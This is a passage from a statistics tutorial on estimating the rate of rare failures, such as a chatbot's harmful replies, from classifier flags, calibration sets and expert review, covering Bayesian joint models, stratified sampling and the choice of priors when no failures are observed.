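The joint model cannot give a negative prevalence, because the prior puts no probability below zero. In the earlier case of 90 flags, where the corrected estimate is negative, the posterior median under the same simplifications would be about 30, with a central 95% interval from about 1 to 79. The posterior gives more weight to false-positive rates below 0.09%, which are compatible with both the low flagged rate and the 2 flags in 2,000 in the calibration set. The posterior is highest at zero, so here too the positive median reflects the constraint and the uniform prior more than evidence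 of failures.

### Filling in the missing labels

Most analysts use Markov chain Monte Carlo instead of a grid. These methods draw a long sequence of random values whose distribution approaches the posterior. *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests* (Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal, 1995) is an early application to prevalence. It had no calibration set, because no available test for the infection was reliable enough to serve as the truth.

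The data came from 162 Cambodian refugees who arrived in Montreal in 1982 and 1983 and took two tests for the parasite *Strongyloides*. The stool examination was positive for 24.7% of them and the blood test for 77.2%. A single test gives only one independent count, the number of positives, from which to estimate three unknowns (prevalence, sensitivity and specificity). Two tests give three independent counts for five unknowns. Earlier methods dealt with this by assuming that some of the rates were known exactly.

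Joseph and colleagues replaced these assumptions with priors. A panel of experts gave ranges for each test, such as 90% to 100% for the specificity of the stool examination, and Joseph and colleagues converted each range into a Beta distribution. That range became Beta(71.25, 3.75), which carries as much information as a calibration set of 75 uninfected people. The 95% interval for prevalence was 21 percentage points wide when they fixed the blood test's sensitivity at 80% and its specificity at 70%, and 76 points wide when they used priors for both rates.

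Their method, the Gibbs sampler, works because the problem would be easy if the true labels were known. It guesses how many of the positive and negative results belong to infected people, estimates the rates as if the guess were correct, and uses those rates to make a new guess. With the company's data and the calibration counts, a cycle that begins at a prevalence of 22 per 100,000, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would go as follows.

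1. Each flagged conversation is a true failure with probability π·Se / (π·Se + (1 − π)·f), or about 17%. The sampler draws the number of true failures from Binomial(120, 0.17) and gets, say, 20.
2. Each of the 99,880 unflagged conversations is a missed failure with probability of about 0.002%. The sampler draws the number of these and gets, say, 2.
3. The deployment sample now has 22 failures and 99,978 non-failures, so the sampler draws a new π from Beta(23, 99,979).
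4. Together with the calibration set, there are 200 flagged failures and 22 missed ones, so it draws a new Se from Beta(201, 23). In the same way, 102 flagged and 101,876 unflagged non-failures give a new f from Beta(103, 101,877).

The next cycle starts from the new rates. After many cycles, a histogram of the sampled values of π approximates its posterior. Ignoring the sampled values of Se and f is equivalent to integrating over them, because the values of π come from cycles with many different error rates. Joseph and colleagues ran 20,500 cycles, discarded the first 500 and repeated each analysis from several starting points to check that the results agreed.

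By 2020 the calculation had become routine. Gelman and Carpenter wrote the three binomial lines almost unchanged in Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models that samples automatically without guessing the missing labels. Their model differs from the 1995 one-test model mainly in taking its information about the error rates from calibration counts instead of expert ranges. The two sources are mathematically interchangeable. With uniform priors, the company's calibration set is equivalent to a Beta(181, 21) prior on sensitivity and a Beta(3, 1999) prior on the false-positive rate. *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* (Gelman and Vehtari, 2022) provides code for building the model in stages.

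### The calibration negatives limit the precision

Enlarging the deployment sample would hardly narrow the company's interval for prevalence. With 100,000 conversations, the central 95% interval runs from about 2 to 115 per 100,000. With an unlimited number and the same flagged rate, it would still run from about 2 to 110.

In the delta-method variance, the term for the false-positive rate does not depend on the size of the deployment sample. With the company's 2,000 known non-failures, this term alone gives a standard error of about 79 per 100,000, more than three times the estimate. Only more known non-failures or a classifier with a lower false-positive rate can reduce it.

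To know a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes

n₀ = 1.96²·f(1 − f) / 0.0001² ≈ 384,000

known non-failures. Dividing by a sensitivity of about 0.9, an error of 0.01 points in f becomes an error of about 11 per 100,000 in the prevalence. The next table gives the posterior for an unlimited deployment sample with a flagged rate of 0.12%, assuming that exactly 0.1% of the calibration non-failures are flagged.

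| Known non-failures | Flagged among them | Posterior median per 100,000 | Central 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 45 | 2 to 110 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 26 | 2 to 63 |
| 384,000 | 384 | 22 | 11 to 33 |

The median also moves towards the corrected estimate as the calibration set grows, because the false-positive rates ruled out by the zero limit on prevalence become improbable anyway. With 384,000 non-failures in the calibration set and only 100,000 deployment conversations, chance variation in the 120 flags would contribute a standard error of about 12 per 100,000 to the prevalence estimate, while uncertainty about f would contribute only about 6.

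Collecting that many non-failures is rarely sensible if experts have to read them. If they read 384,000 random conversations from deployment, they would expect to find about 85 failures. Counting those directly would estimate the prevalence with a standard error of about 2 per 100,000, smaller than the classifier-based estimate would have with the same labels. A large calibration set is useful mainly when labelling it takes little effort, for instance when the non-failures come from a source that could not contain failures. Such a source may differ from real conversations, which would make the assumption of stable error rates harder to defend.

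### Several kinds of failure

A classifier may sort conversations into more than two groups, such as harmless, dangerous advice and harassment. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2024) extends the joint model to any number of classes. Ideally, the model would fully describe how each class generates its cases, which for conversations would mean a probability distribution over all possible texts. Because that is usually intractable, Ziegler and Czyż keep only the classifier's output for each case, which loses information.

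Suppose there are L true classes and the classifier has K possible outputs. The two numbers can differ, so a classifier built for other categories can still be used. Let φ_lk be the probability that a case of true class l receives output k, and let π_l be the share of class l in deployment. The probability that a random deployment case receives output k is then

q_k = π₁·φ_1k + π₂·φ_2k + … + π_L·φ_Lk.

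With two classes and two outputs, one row of the φ table contains Se and 1 − Se, the other contains f and 1 − f, and the formula reduces to the flagged-rate equation. The priors are distributions over sets of shares that add up to one, and the uniform one is the recommended default.

Ziegler and Czyż prove that a few counts contain all the information the data provide about the model's parameters, so the computer does not have to go through every case at each step of the sampling. These are the number of labelled cases of each class l that received each output k, and the number of deployment cases that received each output k. For each class l, the labelled counts follow a multinomial distribution (the extension of the binomial to more than two outcomes) with probabilities φ_l1 to φ_lK. The deployment counts follow another, with probabilities q₁ to q_K. The company's 102,200 conversations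 reduce to six counts: 180, 20, 2, 1,998, 120 and 99,880. Collecting ten times as many conversations would not slow down each sampling step.

The corrected estimate extends to more than two classes by inverting the table of φ values. This inversion is unstable if two classes receive almost the same outputs, and the Bayesian version avoids it. In one example, the classifier recognises class 1 well but sorts classes 2 and 3 nearly at random. The posterior for the share of class 1 is narrow, while the posteriors for the other two are wide. A company whose classifier confuses two kinds of harm could learn their combined prevalence but not how much of it each kind accounts for.

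### What the consistency theorem covers

Ziegler and Czyż also prove that their method's maximum a posteriori estimate, the combination of values at which the joint posterior is highest, is accurate when there are enough data. For any margin of error and any probability below 1, there are labelled and unlabelled sample sizes at which this estimate is within that margin of the true values with at least that probability.

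The theorem has four conditions. The error rates must be stable. The table of φ values must have full rank, which with two classes means that Se differs from f, and all its entries must be strictly positive. All the true class shares must also be strictly positive. The prior must be continuous and positive everywhere.

The third condition excludes a true prevalence of exactly zero, so the theorem does not cover a system that never fails. The method probably still works there, because with a smooth prior the posterior should concentrate near zero as both data sets grow. Ziegler and Czyż compare their theorem to the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which credible and confidence intervals come to agree in large samples. That comparison does not hold at zero, because the standard form of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem requires the true value to be away from the edge of its range. At zero the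 posterior is cut off on one side and never becomes a bell curve.

Even for prevalences above zero, the theorem does not specify how large the samples must be, and for rare failures they may have to be very large. It also does not establish the coverage of the intervals. With uniform priors and two classes, the maximum a posteriori estimate equals the corrected estimate whenever the latter is valid. For the company it is 22 per 100,000, whereas the posterior mean is about 48. Both approach the true prevalence as the samples grow, but with 2,000 non-failures they differ by about a factor of two. Ziegler and Czyż advise against relying on the maximum and recommend using the whole posterior, or its mean if a single number is needed.

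### Scores instead of flags

Many classifiers give each case a score between 0 and 1 and flag the case when its score passes a threshold. Keeping only the flag discards information, since a case that barely passes the threshold counts the same as one with a score of 0.999. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) introduces Precise Quantifier, a joint model that keeps more of this information. The paper's motivating problem is estimating, from genetic sequences, what share of circulating viruses resists an antibody treatment.

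Precise Quantifier divides the scores into bins. Let p⁺_k be the probability that a true failure's score falls in bin k, and p⁻_k the same probability for a non-failure. If the calibration set has v⁺_k failures and v⁻_k non-failures in bin k, and the deployment sample has t_k cases there, the log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

Σ_k [ t_k·log(π·p⁺_k + (1 − π)·p⁻_k) + v⁺_k·log p⁺_k + v⁻_k·log p⁻_k ].

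With two bins, one on each side of the threshold, this is the yes-or-no model. With more bins, a deployment case counts as stronger evidence of failure when its bin is common among known failures and rare among known non-failures. The defaults are uniform priors and eight bins, with edges chosen so that each bin contains the same number of calibration cases. The paper uses these edges instead of equally spaced ones because they still work when the classifier's scores are systematically too high.

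That default suits calibration sets in which both classes are common, and in the paper's experiments at least 46% of the calibration cases were positive. It would work badly for the company, because only 200 of its 2,200 calibration cases are failures. Eight equal bins would hold 275 cases each, so the top bin would contain at least 75 non-failures, or 3.75% of the 2,000. In deployment, about 3,750 harmless conversations would fall in that bin. That number varies by about 60 from sample to sample, so the 22 or so real failures would be too few to detect. The simple flag, with its false-positive rate of 0.1%, separates the classes much better.

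The company could instead use narrow bins at the top of the scale. But even if none of its 2,000 known non-failures scored above 0.99, up to 0.15% of non-failures could still score that high, as with the earlier calibration set that had no false positives. The top bin may therefore include some non-failures. Binning can get more information from a given calibration set, but it cannot show that a false-positive rate is below the limit set by the number of known non-failures.

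### The population and the sample at hand

Igiraneza and colleagues distinguish between π, the prevalence of failures in the population the deployment sample came from, and the prevalence in the sample itself. At a population rate of 22 per 100,000, a sample of 100,000 contains 22 failures on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 5.

To estimate the sample prevalence, Precise Quantifier takes each posterior draw of the rates and calculates the probability that a case in each bin is a failure. It then draws the number of failures in each bin from a binomial distribution, adds these and divides by the sample size. The total number of failures is the same quantity that the Gibbs sampler draws in its first two steps. The paper calls the resulting range a prediction interval. It evaluates the method on sample prevalence because the share of positives in a labelled benchmark is known.

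A company needs the sample prevalence to know how many users received harmful replies last month, and the population prevalence to know what rate to expect from the same system next month. The choice hardly affects the running example, because uncertainty about the false-positive rate is several times larger than the chance variation in the number of failures. The choice matters when the sample is small or the classifier is very accurate. If experts labelled every conversation in a sample, the company would know the sample prevalence exactly but would still need an interval for the population prevalence.

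The sample prevalence can also be exactly zero, because it is a count divided by the sample size. Its posterior therefore assigns some probability to zero failures, whereas under a smooth prior the posterior for π assigns none to π = 0. For the company, the probability of zero failures is about 1%. That figure depends heavily on the uniform prior, under which every number of failures from 0 to 100,000 is equally likely in advance.

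### When the error rates change in deployment

All of these models share the error rates between the calibration set and deployment. If the rates differ, the posterior is centred on the wrong value, and more data make it narrower without moving it to the right one. The size of the error can be calculated. Let f_c be the false-positive rate in the calibration set and f_d the rate in deployment. With unlimited data, the corrected estimate converges to

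π + (1 − π)·(f_d − f_c) / (Se − f_c).

The last term does not shrink as failures become rarer, so a rise in the false-positive rate produces apparent failures even in a system that has none. A change in sensitivity from Se_c to Se_d only multiplies the estimate by (Se_d − f)/(Se_c − f), so an estimate of zero stays at zero. When prevalence is near zero, a small drift in the false-positive rate is therefore a more serious problem than a large drift in sensitivity.

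Ziegler and Czyż found that errors remained tolerable in simulations when the classifier's accuracy differed by up to 0.05 between the two data sets, but the most common of the five classes in those simulations made up 70% of cases. An absolute change of 0.05 in the false-positive rate would be more than 200 times the company's estimated prevalence. Precise Quantifier also needs more stability than the yes-or-no model, because the share of each class that falls in each bin must stay the same, not only the share above one threshold.

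The posterior shows little sign of drift in the classifier's false-positive rate. If the rate rises, the joint model cannot distinguish the extra flags from true failures. If it falls far enough, the flagged rate drops below any value the calibration set makes plausible, and the posterior for prevalence concentrates near zero. An analyst might notice that conflict, but only if the calibration set is large enough to estimate the false-positive rate precisely.

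Gelman and Carpenter describe a hierarchical model that allows for drift explicitly. Each data set j has its own specificity and sensitivity, and the log-odds of these rates vary around a common mean:

logit(Sp_j) ~ Normal(μ, σ),

with a similar line for sensitivity. The standard deviation σ measures how much the rate changes from one setting to another. If σ is zero, all data sets share one rate and the earlier model returns. If σ is 1 and a typical sensitivity is 0.8, sensitivities would commonly range from about 0.60 to 0.92.

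Estimating σ requires several calibration sets from different settings. Gelman and Carpenter had three sensitivity studies, which were too few, so they relied on a fairly strong prior for σ. A company with one calibration set has no evidence about σ and must choose a value for it by judgement.

Even a modest σ has a large effect. Suppose an unlimited calibration set showed that the typical false-positive rate is 0.1%, but σ were 0.3, so the rate in any one setting would usually fall between 0.074% and 0.135%. With a flagged rate of 0.12% and a uniform prior on prevalence, the posterior median would be about 33 per 100,000, with a central 95% interval of about 2 to 74. That is slightly wider than the interval from 20,000 non-failures with no drift. Beyond that point, more calibration data from elsewhere add almost nothing, and only labels on the deployment conversations can reduce the uncertainty.

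## Expert review of flagged and unflagged cases

If the classifier's error rates may have changed in deployment, experts can label random samples of the deployment conversations it flagged and those it didn't. The classifier then only sorts conversations into the two groups, so its error rates don't need to be stable. The design still requires evidence about the unflagged group, where failures are hardest to find.

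### Splitting the prevalence by flag

Let r₁ be the share of flagged conversations that are failures and r₀ the share of unflagged conversations that are. Every failure is in one group or the other, so

π = q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₀.

The company knows how many conversations fall in each group, and the experts' samples provide r₁ and r₀. Sensitivity and specificity do not appear in the formula, so a poor classifier cannot bias the result, though it does make the estimate less precise for a given number of labels.

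Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommend this kind of sampling for platforms that must report the accuracy of their automated moderation under EU law. They built a ten-keyword filter for toxic comments and ran it on about 1.7 million comments from news sites. The filter was right about nearly 95% of comments but caught only a third of the toxic ones. To measure what it had missed, they grouped the unflagged comments by a second classifier's score and labelled a random sample from each group. The best version of this method needed about half as many labels as a plain random sample. However, 4.1% of the unflagged comments were toxic, a prevalence well above the near-zero range.

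### No failures among 2,000 unflagged conversations

Suppose the company's experts read all 120 flagged conversations and 2,000 of the unflagged ones.

| Group | Conversations | Read by experts | Failures found | Estimated failures per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 120 | 24 | 24 |
| Unflagged | 99,880 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

The simple estimate is 24 per 100,000, close to the corrected estimate of 22. The 24 failures are now certain because experts have read them, so the false-positive rate no longer matters. A normal-approximation interval would run from about 14 to 34 per 100,000, but it includes no uncertainty about the unflagged group.

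The experts read only 2% of the unflagged group. By the rule of three, the one-sided 95% upper limit for r₀ is about 150 per 100,000, so the classifier may have missed up to six times as many failures as it caught.

The Bayesian version gives each rate its own Beta posterior. With uniform priors, one round of the simulation goes as follows.

1. Draw the flagged rate q from Beta(121, 99,881).
2. Draw r₁ from Beta(25, 97), since 24 of the 120 flagged conversations were failures.
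3. Draw r₀ from Beta(1, 2001), since none of the 2,000 unflagged conversations was.
4. Calculate π = q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₀.

After many rounds, the middle 95% of the values of π form a credible interval. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, used the same approach for document searches in lawsuits, where each side needs to know how many relevant documents a search missed. His 40,000 draws took about 50 milliseconds on a single processor.

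The next table shows the results per 100,000 conversations. Both rows use uniform priors for q and r₁ and differ only in the prior for r₀.

| Prior for r₀ | Mean of r₀ | One-sided 95% limit for r₀ | Mean of π | Central 95% interval for π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50 | 150 | 75 | 23 to 210 |
| Jeffreys | 25 | 96 | 50 | 19 to 150 |

The experts found no failures in the unflagged sample, but the unflagged group still accounts for two thirds of the estimate under the uniform prior and half of it under the Jeffreys prior. It also accounts for at least 98% of the variance. Each conversation in the unflagged sample stands for about 50 in the group, and so does each imaginary failure added by the prior. The uniform prior adds one imaginary failure, which counts as about 50 in the estimate, and the Jeffreys prior adds half of one, which counts as about 25.

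Experts have already read all the flagged conversations, so studying them further cannot improve the estimate. To lower the limit for r₀ to 24 per 100,000, the number of failures already found, they would have to read about 12,500 unflagged conversations and find no failures.

The choice of prior also affects conclusions about this batch of conversations. The batch has exactly 24 flagged failures, so only the number of failures among the 97,880 unread conversations is unknown. The probability that these contain no failures is about 2% under the uniform prior and 14% under the Jeffreys prior. For questions about a finite batch, Webber recommends the beta-binomial distribution, which describes the number of failures in the batch instead of the underlying rate.

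### Using the calibration sensitivity instead

The calibration set gives another estimate of the missed failures. If the classifier's sensitivity in deployment was also 0.9, the 24 failures it caught imply a total of 24 / 0.9 ≈ 27, so it missed about 3. Allowing for sampling error in the 180 out of 200 gives a range of only 2 to 4. The estimated prevalence is then 27 per 100,000, about half the figure under the Jeffreys prior.

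This inference assumes that the 200 known failures were as easy to catch as the failures in deployment. At 22 failures per 100,000 conversations, finding 200 by random sampling would mean reading about 900,000 conversations, so the company almost certainly found them some other way, perhaps through user complaints, keyword searches or staff attempts to provoke harmful replies. These methods tend to find conspicuous failures, which a classifier is also more likely to catch. If the company had collected them from the classifier's own flags, the measured sensitivity would be 100% no matter how many failures the classifier missed.

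The 2,000 unflagged conversations provide only a weak check on the classifier's sensitivity. If its sensitivity in deployment were a third, the classifier would have missed 48 failures, and a random sample of 2,000 unflagged conversations would contain none of them about 38% of the time. At a sensitivity of 0.9, the sample would contain no missed failures about 95% of the time. The experts found none, which is therefore only two and a half times as likely under the higher sensitivity. Taken alone, their review is compatible with a sensitivity as low as about 14%.

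Webber says that for estimates like this, stronger assumptions give tighter bounds but shift the uncertainty to whether the assumptions hold. An early example is *Bayesian Stratified Sampling to Assess Corpus Utility*, which estimated how many documents in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, were useful. The investigators divided the documents into groups by visible characteristics, gave each group its own prior and read 200 documents. Their estimate was substantially tighter than one from a similar sample without prior expectations, but the extra precision depends on the priors being sound.

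### When an enriched sample is valid

Failures make up 9% of the company's calibration set and perhaps 0.02% of its deployment conversations. This enrichment does not by itself bias the estimates of sensitivity or specificity. Sensitivity is the share of failures that the classifier catches, so including ten times as many failures multiplies both the caught and the missed ones by ten and leaves the share unchanged. The same holds for specificity among the non-failures. However, the cases must be a random draw within each true class, so that a failure the classifier catches is no more likely to enter the set than one it misses.

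Selecting cases by flag or by score violates this requirement. Suppose the company treated the 2,120 conversations its experts have just read as a new calibration set. The classifier flagged 96 of the set's 2,096 non-failures, an apparent false-positive rate of 4.6%. But the set contains every flagged conversation and only one in 50 of the unflagged ones. Weighting each unflagged conversation by 50 gives 96 flags among about 99,976 non-failures, or 0.096%, close to the 0.1% from the original calibration set. Using the unweighted rate would give a corrected prevalence estimate of about −4.7%.

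Sensitivity is distorted in the opposite direction. If the experts had found one failure among the 2,000 unflagged conversations, the unweighted sensitivity would be 24 out of 25, or 96%. That one case would represent about 50 missed failures, so the weighted sensitivity would be 24 out of 74, or about 32%. Weighting each case by one divided by its probability of selection corrects this, so the company must record those probabilities when it draws the sample.

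*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) applies this to police reports of car crashes, which it searches for pregnancies and fetal harm. A text filter picks out candidate reports, and a model then scores them. The validation sample oversamples reports with scores around 0.30, where the model is least certain, and the paper lists the selection probabilities. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction only to the candidate reports, about 78% of which are real cases, so the prevalence being corrected is not near zero. The reports that the filter misses still need a separate estimate, as do the company's unflagged conversations.

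### How many flagged cases to review

Reading all the flags is practical when there are 120 of them. An email provider may have millions, and must decide how to divide its labels. Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, studied this for Yahoo Mail, whose classifiers sort messages into categories such as travel and invoices. They wanted to know each classifier's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct (r₁), and its recall, which is another name for sensitivity. In terms of the two groups,

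recall = q·r₁ / (q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₀).

In an illustrative example, editors label 5,000 random emails. The classifier flags 160 of them, 138 correctly, and misses 108 that belong to the category. The precision is 86.3%, with a margin of error of 5.3 percentage points, and the recall is 56.1%, with a margin of 6.2 points. Yahoo wanted both margins to be at most 5 points.

Sampling more of the flagged emails always narrows the interval for precision. For recall there is a best amount, because with a fixed budget each extra flagged email replaces an unflagged one. If k is the number of flagged emails divided by the number of unflagged ones, the best over-sampling ratio is

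s* = (1/k)·√(Ω₀/Ω₁), where Ω₁ = r₁/(1 − r₁) and Ω₀ = r₀/(1 − r₀).

In the example, s* is about 1.8, so a flagged email should be 1.8 times as likely to be sampled as an unflagged one. For a production classifier with nearly the same precision and recall, Shang and colleagues calculated that 265 flagged and 4,340 unflagged emails would meet the target, which still puts about 94% of the labels in the unflagged group. Webber reached a similar conclusion for document searches. In the cases he examined, giving 80% of the labels to unretrieved documents produced an interval for recall reasonably close to the narrowest.

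The Bayesian intervals from Yahoo predict the precision and recall estimates that the next round of labelling will produce. Shang and colleagues construct them by combining Beta posteriors for r₁ and r₀ with the sampling noise of a future test. The intervals suit routine monitoring, where an estimate outside the interval suggests that the classifier has changed. They are wider than ordinary credible intervals for the true precision and recall because the next sample adds its own noise.

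In simulations, these prediction intervals for recall contained the next estimate between 93.0% and 96.2% of the time, against a target of 95%. But the classifier flagged at least about 1% of emails, and under the paper's settings each sample contained an average of at least nine positives it had missed. The company's sample of 2,000 unflagged conversations would contain an average of one missed positive if r₀ were 50 per 100,000, and far fewer if the sensitivity really is 0.9. The paper's default prior would also fail here because it adds no imaginary cases. After zero failures in 2,000, the posterior for r₀ would be Beta(0, 2000), which is not a valid distribution. The company has to choose a prior that adds some imaginary cases, and that choice largely determines the estimate.

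### Sampling by score at YouTube

Google uses scores, which contain more information than flags, to find rule-breaking videos for its raters. Uniform samples usually contain too few violations to reach Liu's target of about 100, so Google samples high-scoring videos at a higher rate and gives them correspondingly less weight in the estimate. A video that is 20 times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling counts for a twentieth as much.

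The method works best when a video's chance of selection, relative to plain random sampling, is proportional to √g, where g is the share of videos with the same score that break the rules. Google usually estimates g from past samples because developers often train classifiers on data with extra violations, which makes the scores inaccurate as probabilities. Since uploaders may adapt to the classifier, Liu suggests drawing 10% to 50% of the sample without regard to score, which keeps any one video from getting an extreme weight.

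Google then divides the videos into bands by score, estimates the share of violations in each band and weights the bands by their known sizes. With two bands, this is the formula for flagged and unflagged cases. Banding also helps when some reviews are unfinished. If raters start with the highest scores, the missing reviews are mostly of low-scoring videos, and a simple weighted average may be biased. The banded estimate avoids this as long as the missing reviews within each band are unrelated to whether the video breaks the rules. If violations take longer to confirm, the estimate will still be too low. The method more than tripled the number of violations in Google's samples and narrowed the interval by more than 30%.

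Standard errors are least reliable in the low-scoring bands. In Liu's example with 1,000 videos, samples with no violations in the low-risk band had standard errors 40% too small on average. Score-based sampling makes such samples more common because it takes fewer videos from that band.

Adding imaginary failures through a prior can fix the zero-width interval, but it can also make the estimate too high when there are several bands. Suppose the company split its unflagged conversations into five equal bands, read 400 from each and found no failures. With a uniform prior in every band, the posterior mean would be 1/402, or about 250 per 100,000, in each band and for the whole unflagged group. With 2,000 conversations read from a single band it was 50, because the prior added one imaginary failure instead of five. With Jeffreys priors, splitting the group into five bands would raise the mean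 from 25 to 125.

This probably explains why two tests of the Jeffreys prior disagree. Liu simulated five bands and found that the Jeffreys interval had too little coverage in small samples, usually because its lower end was above the true prevalence. Webber simulated two groups, in collections where 0.3% to 11.5% of documents were relevant, and the Jeffreys interval for recall averaged 95% coverage, compared with 86% for the normal approximation. Liu prefers a stratified Wilson interval, which adjusts each band by an amount that depends on the width of the overall interval, and advises merging bands that contain no violations.

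### Mistakes in the labels

Expert labels are also expensive, and some companies now use language models to produce them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that draws a daily sample using the number of views and a risk score. A language model labels the sample, and human experts check some of its labels. The risk score affects only which items enter the sample, so changes in the scoring model mostly change the width of the interval, not the estimate. The interval is a normal approximation, so it has zero width whenever the sample contains no violations, which is most likely for rarely violated policies and small segments of users.

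Pinterest can correct for the language model's errors with the Rogan–Gladen formula, but in production it prefers to monitor the error rates and leave the main figure uncorrected. Leaving it uncorrected is risky when prevalence is near zero. If a labeller wrongly marked one in 1,000 harmless conversations as a failure, the company's unflagged sample would contain two false failures on average. Each stands for 50 conversations, so they would add 100 per 100,000 to the estimate, four times the number of real failures among the flags. Webber gives the same warning about human assessors and suggests having a more authoritative assessor check a sample of their labels. When failures are rare, a second expert can reread every apparent failure in the unflagged sample, because there will be only a few. Finding the failures that the first reader overlooked would also require rereading the other conversations.

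## How the prior decides the answer when failures are few

In the company's expert review, half or more of the estimated prevalence came from the prior for the unflagged group. The formula for the posterior mean shows why. If experts label n random conversations and find k failures, a Beta(a, b) prior gives a mean of

(a + k) / (a + b + n).

The prior's a imaginary failures change little when there are 50 real ones, but if k is zero they are the entire numerator.

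The next table compares the two standard weak priors with Beta(1, 9999), which is equivalent to reading 10,000 conversations and finding one failure. A company might hold such a prior if it had measured a similar model.

| Prior | Prior mean | Posterior mean, 0 failures in 1,000 | One-sided 95% limit, 0 failures in 1,000 | Posterior mean, 50 failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.10% | 0.30% | 5.09% |
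| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 50% | 0.05% | 0.19% | 5.04% |
| Beta(1, 9999) | 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.027% | 0.46% |

With 50 failures in 1,000 conversations, the two weak priors give posterior means within 1% of each other. With no failures, those means differ by a factor of two, and the strong prior's posterior mean is about a tenth of the uniform prior's. The 1,000 clean conversations barely change the strong prior's mean, which was already 0.010%. Even with 50 failures, the strong prior gives a prevalence of 0.46%, less than a tenth of the share the experts found.

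When no failures are found in n conversations, the posterior mean is 1/(n + 2) under the uniform prior and ½/(n + 1) under the Jeffreys prior, so the first estimate stays about twice the second however large n gets. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, shows that the prior's influence depends on the number of events and persists at every sample size. With one failure in a very large sample, about 74% of the posterior lies above the observed share under the uniform prior and about 57% under the Jeffreys prior. Kerman proposes Beta(⅓, ⅓) as a default because it splits the posterior almost evenly around the observed share.

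After 0 failures in 1,000, the Beta(⅓, ⅓) prior gives a mean of 0.033% and an upper limit of about 0.15%, both lower than either standard prior gives. Kerman's criterion doesn't support these figures, because Kerman claims that the posterior is split evenly around the observed share only for samples with at least one event and one non-event. When the observed share is zero, the whole posterior lies above it under any of these priors.

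An analyst can't judge a prior harmless before seeing the data. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, give an example with 75 trials, where almost any reasonable prior will do if 40 are successes, but the prior needs great care if all 75 are successes.

### Putting probability on exactly zero

Since a Beta prior gives no probability to a prevalence of exactly zero, an analyst who thinks zero is possible can add it as a separate case. Let p₀ be the prior probability that the prevalence is exactly zero, and let a Beta distribution, the remainder, describe it otherwise. If n conversations contain no failures, Bayes' rule gives

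P(π = 0 | no failures) = p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)·m),

where m is the probability of n clean conversations averaged over the remainder. The next table starts from even odds on zero (p₀ = ½) and adds 1,000 clean conversations.

| Remainder | m | Probability of zero afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Jeffreys | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| Beta(1, 9999) | 90.9% | 52.4% |

The 99.9% probability that the model never fails mostly reflects how implausible the alternative was. A uniform remainder of the prior gives even odds that more than half of all conversations are failures, and 1,000 clean conversations rule that out. They are only weak evidence against a prevalence of 10 per 100,000, at which a sample of 1,000 would be clean about 90% of the time. If the remainder is concentrated on such values, the probability of zero stays close to one half.

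The effect is worse when the data are classifier flags. In the running example, no prevalence fits the counts much better than zero does. If the company started with a 50% probability that the prevalence is zero and spread the other 50% uniformly between 0 and 1, it would end up about 99.9% sure that its model never gives a harmful reply, although the corrected estimate is 22 per 100,000. If it spread the other 50% according to a Beta(1, 9999) distribution instead, it would stay about 50% sure.

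Assigning prior probability to a failure rate of exactly zero is defensible when there is a specific reason to think the failure might be impossible. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, argue that safety-critical software may contain no faults that matter if it is simple and its developers have formally proved its important properties. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) likewise confine the idea to systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect". Zero is a serious possibility for unauthorised payments by an AI agent that has no access to a payment tool. There is no comparable reason to expect zero harmful replies from a chatbot that can write any sentence, and the chance that it never gives one to millions of users is close to nil.

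The evidence that the failure probability is exactly zero is also indirect. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest relying on earlier products from the same development process that were fault-free, but they concede that nobody can know this. At most, those products are known to have passed close scrutiny and run for a long time without trouble. They therefore place the prior probability at a small value close to zero instead of at zero. This assumption is more natural for a chatbot, and it avoids the absurd result that a single confirmed failure eliminates a belief held with 99.9% confidence.

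### Weak priors and the rule of three

Statisticians disagree about which prior to use when there are no events. *A Comparison of Bayes–Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2008) examines this case ("Bayes–Laplace" is another name for the uniform prior). As Kerman describes its argument, priors with a shape parameter below 1, especially one close to zero, influence the posterior too much. The Jeffreys density is infinite at zero, so before any data it gives prevalences below 1 per 100,000 about 200 times as much probability as the uniform prior does. A sample with no events then adds to the weight the Jeffreys prior already gave tiny values.

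*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) uses the rule of three as an outside benchmark and shows that, among the common weak priors, only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner agree with it. The benchmark is attractive because the exact limit behind the rule has guaranteed coverage and needs no prior, but not everyone accepts it. In *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, Semkow (2023) found no acceptable solution in classical statistics for detectors that count no events, so he turned to Bayesian methods. In a talk titled *Can we please agree on this interval for the binomial parameter?* (2013), Tuyl defended the uniform prior for analyses meant to "let the data speak for themselves", against Berger and Bernardo, who recommend the Jeffreys prior.

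The uniform prior is not neutral either. It gives 90% of its probability to prevalences above 10% and only 0.1% to those below 0.1%, which is implausible for harmful replies from a commercial chatbot. That is why the posterior mean is as high as about 100 per 100,000 after 1,000 conversations with no harmful replies.

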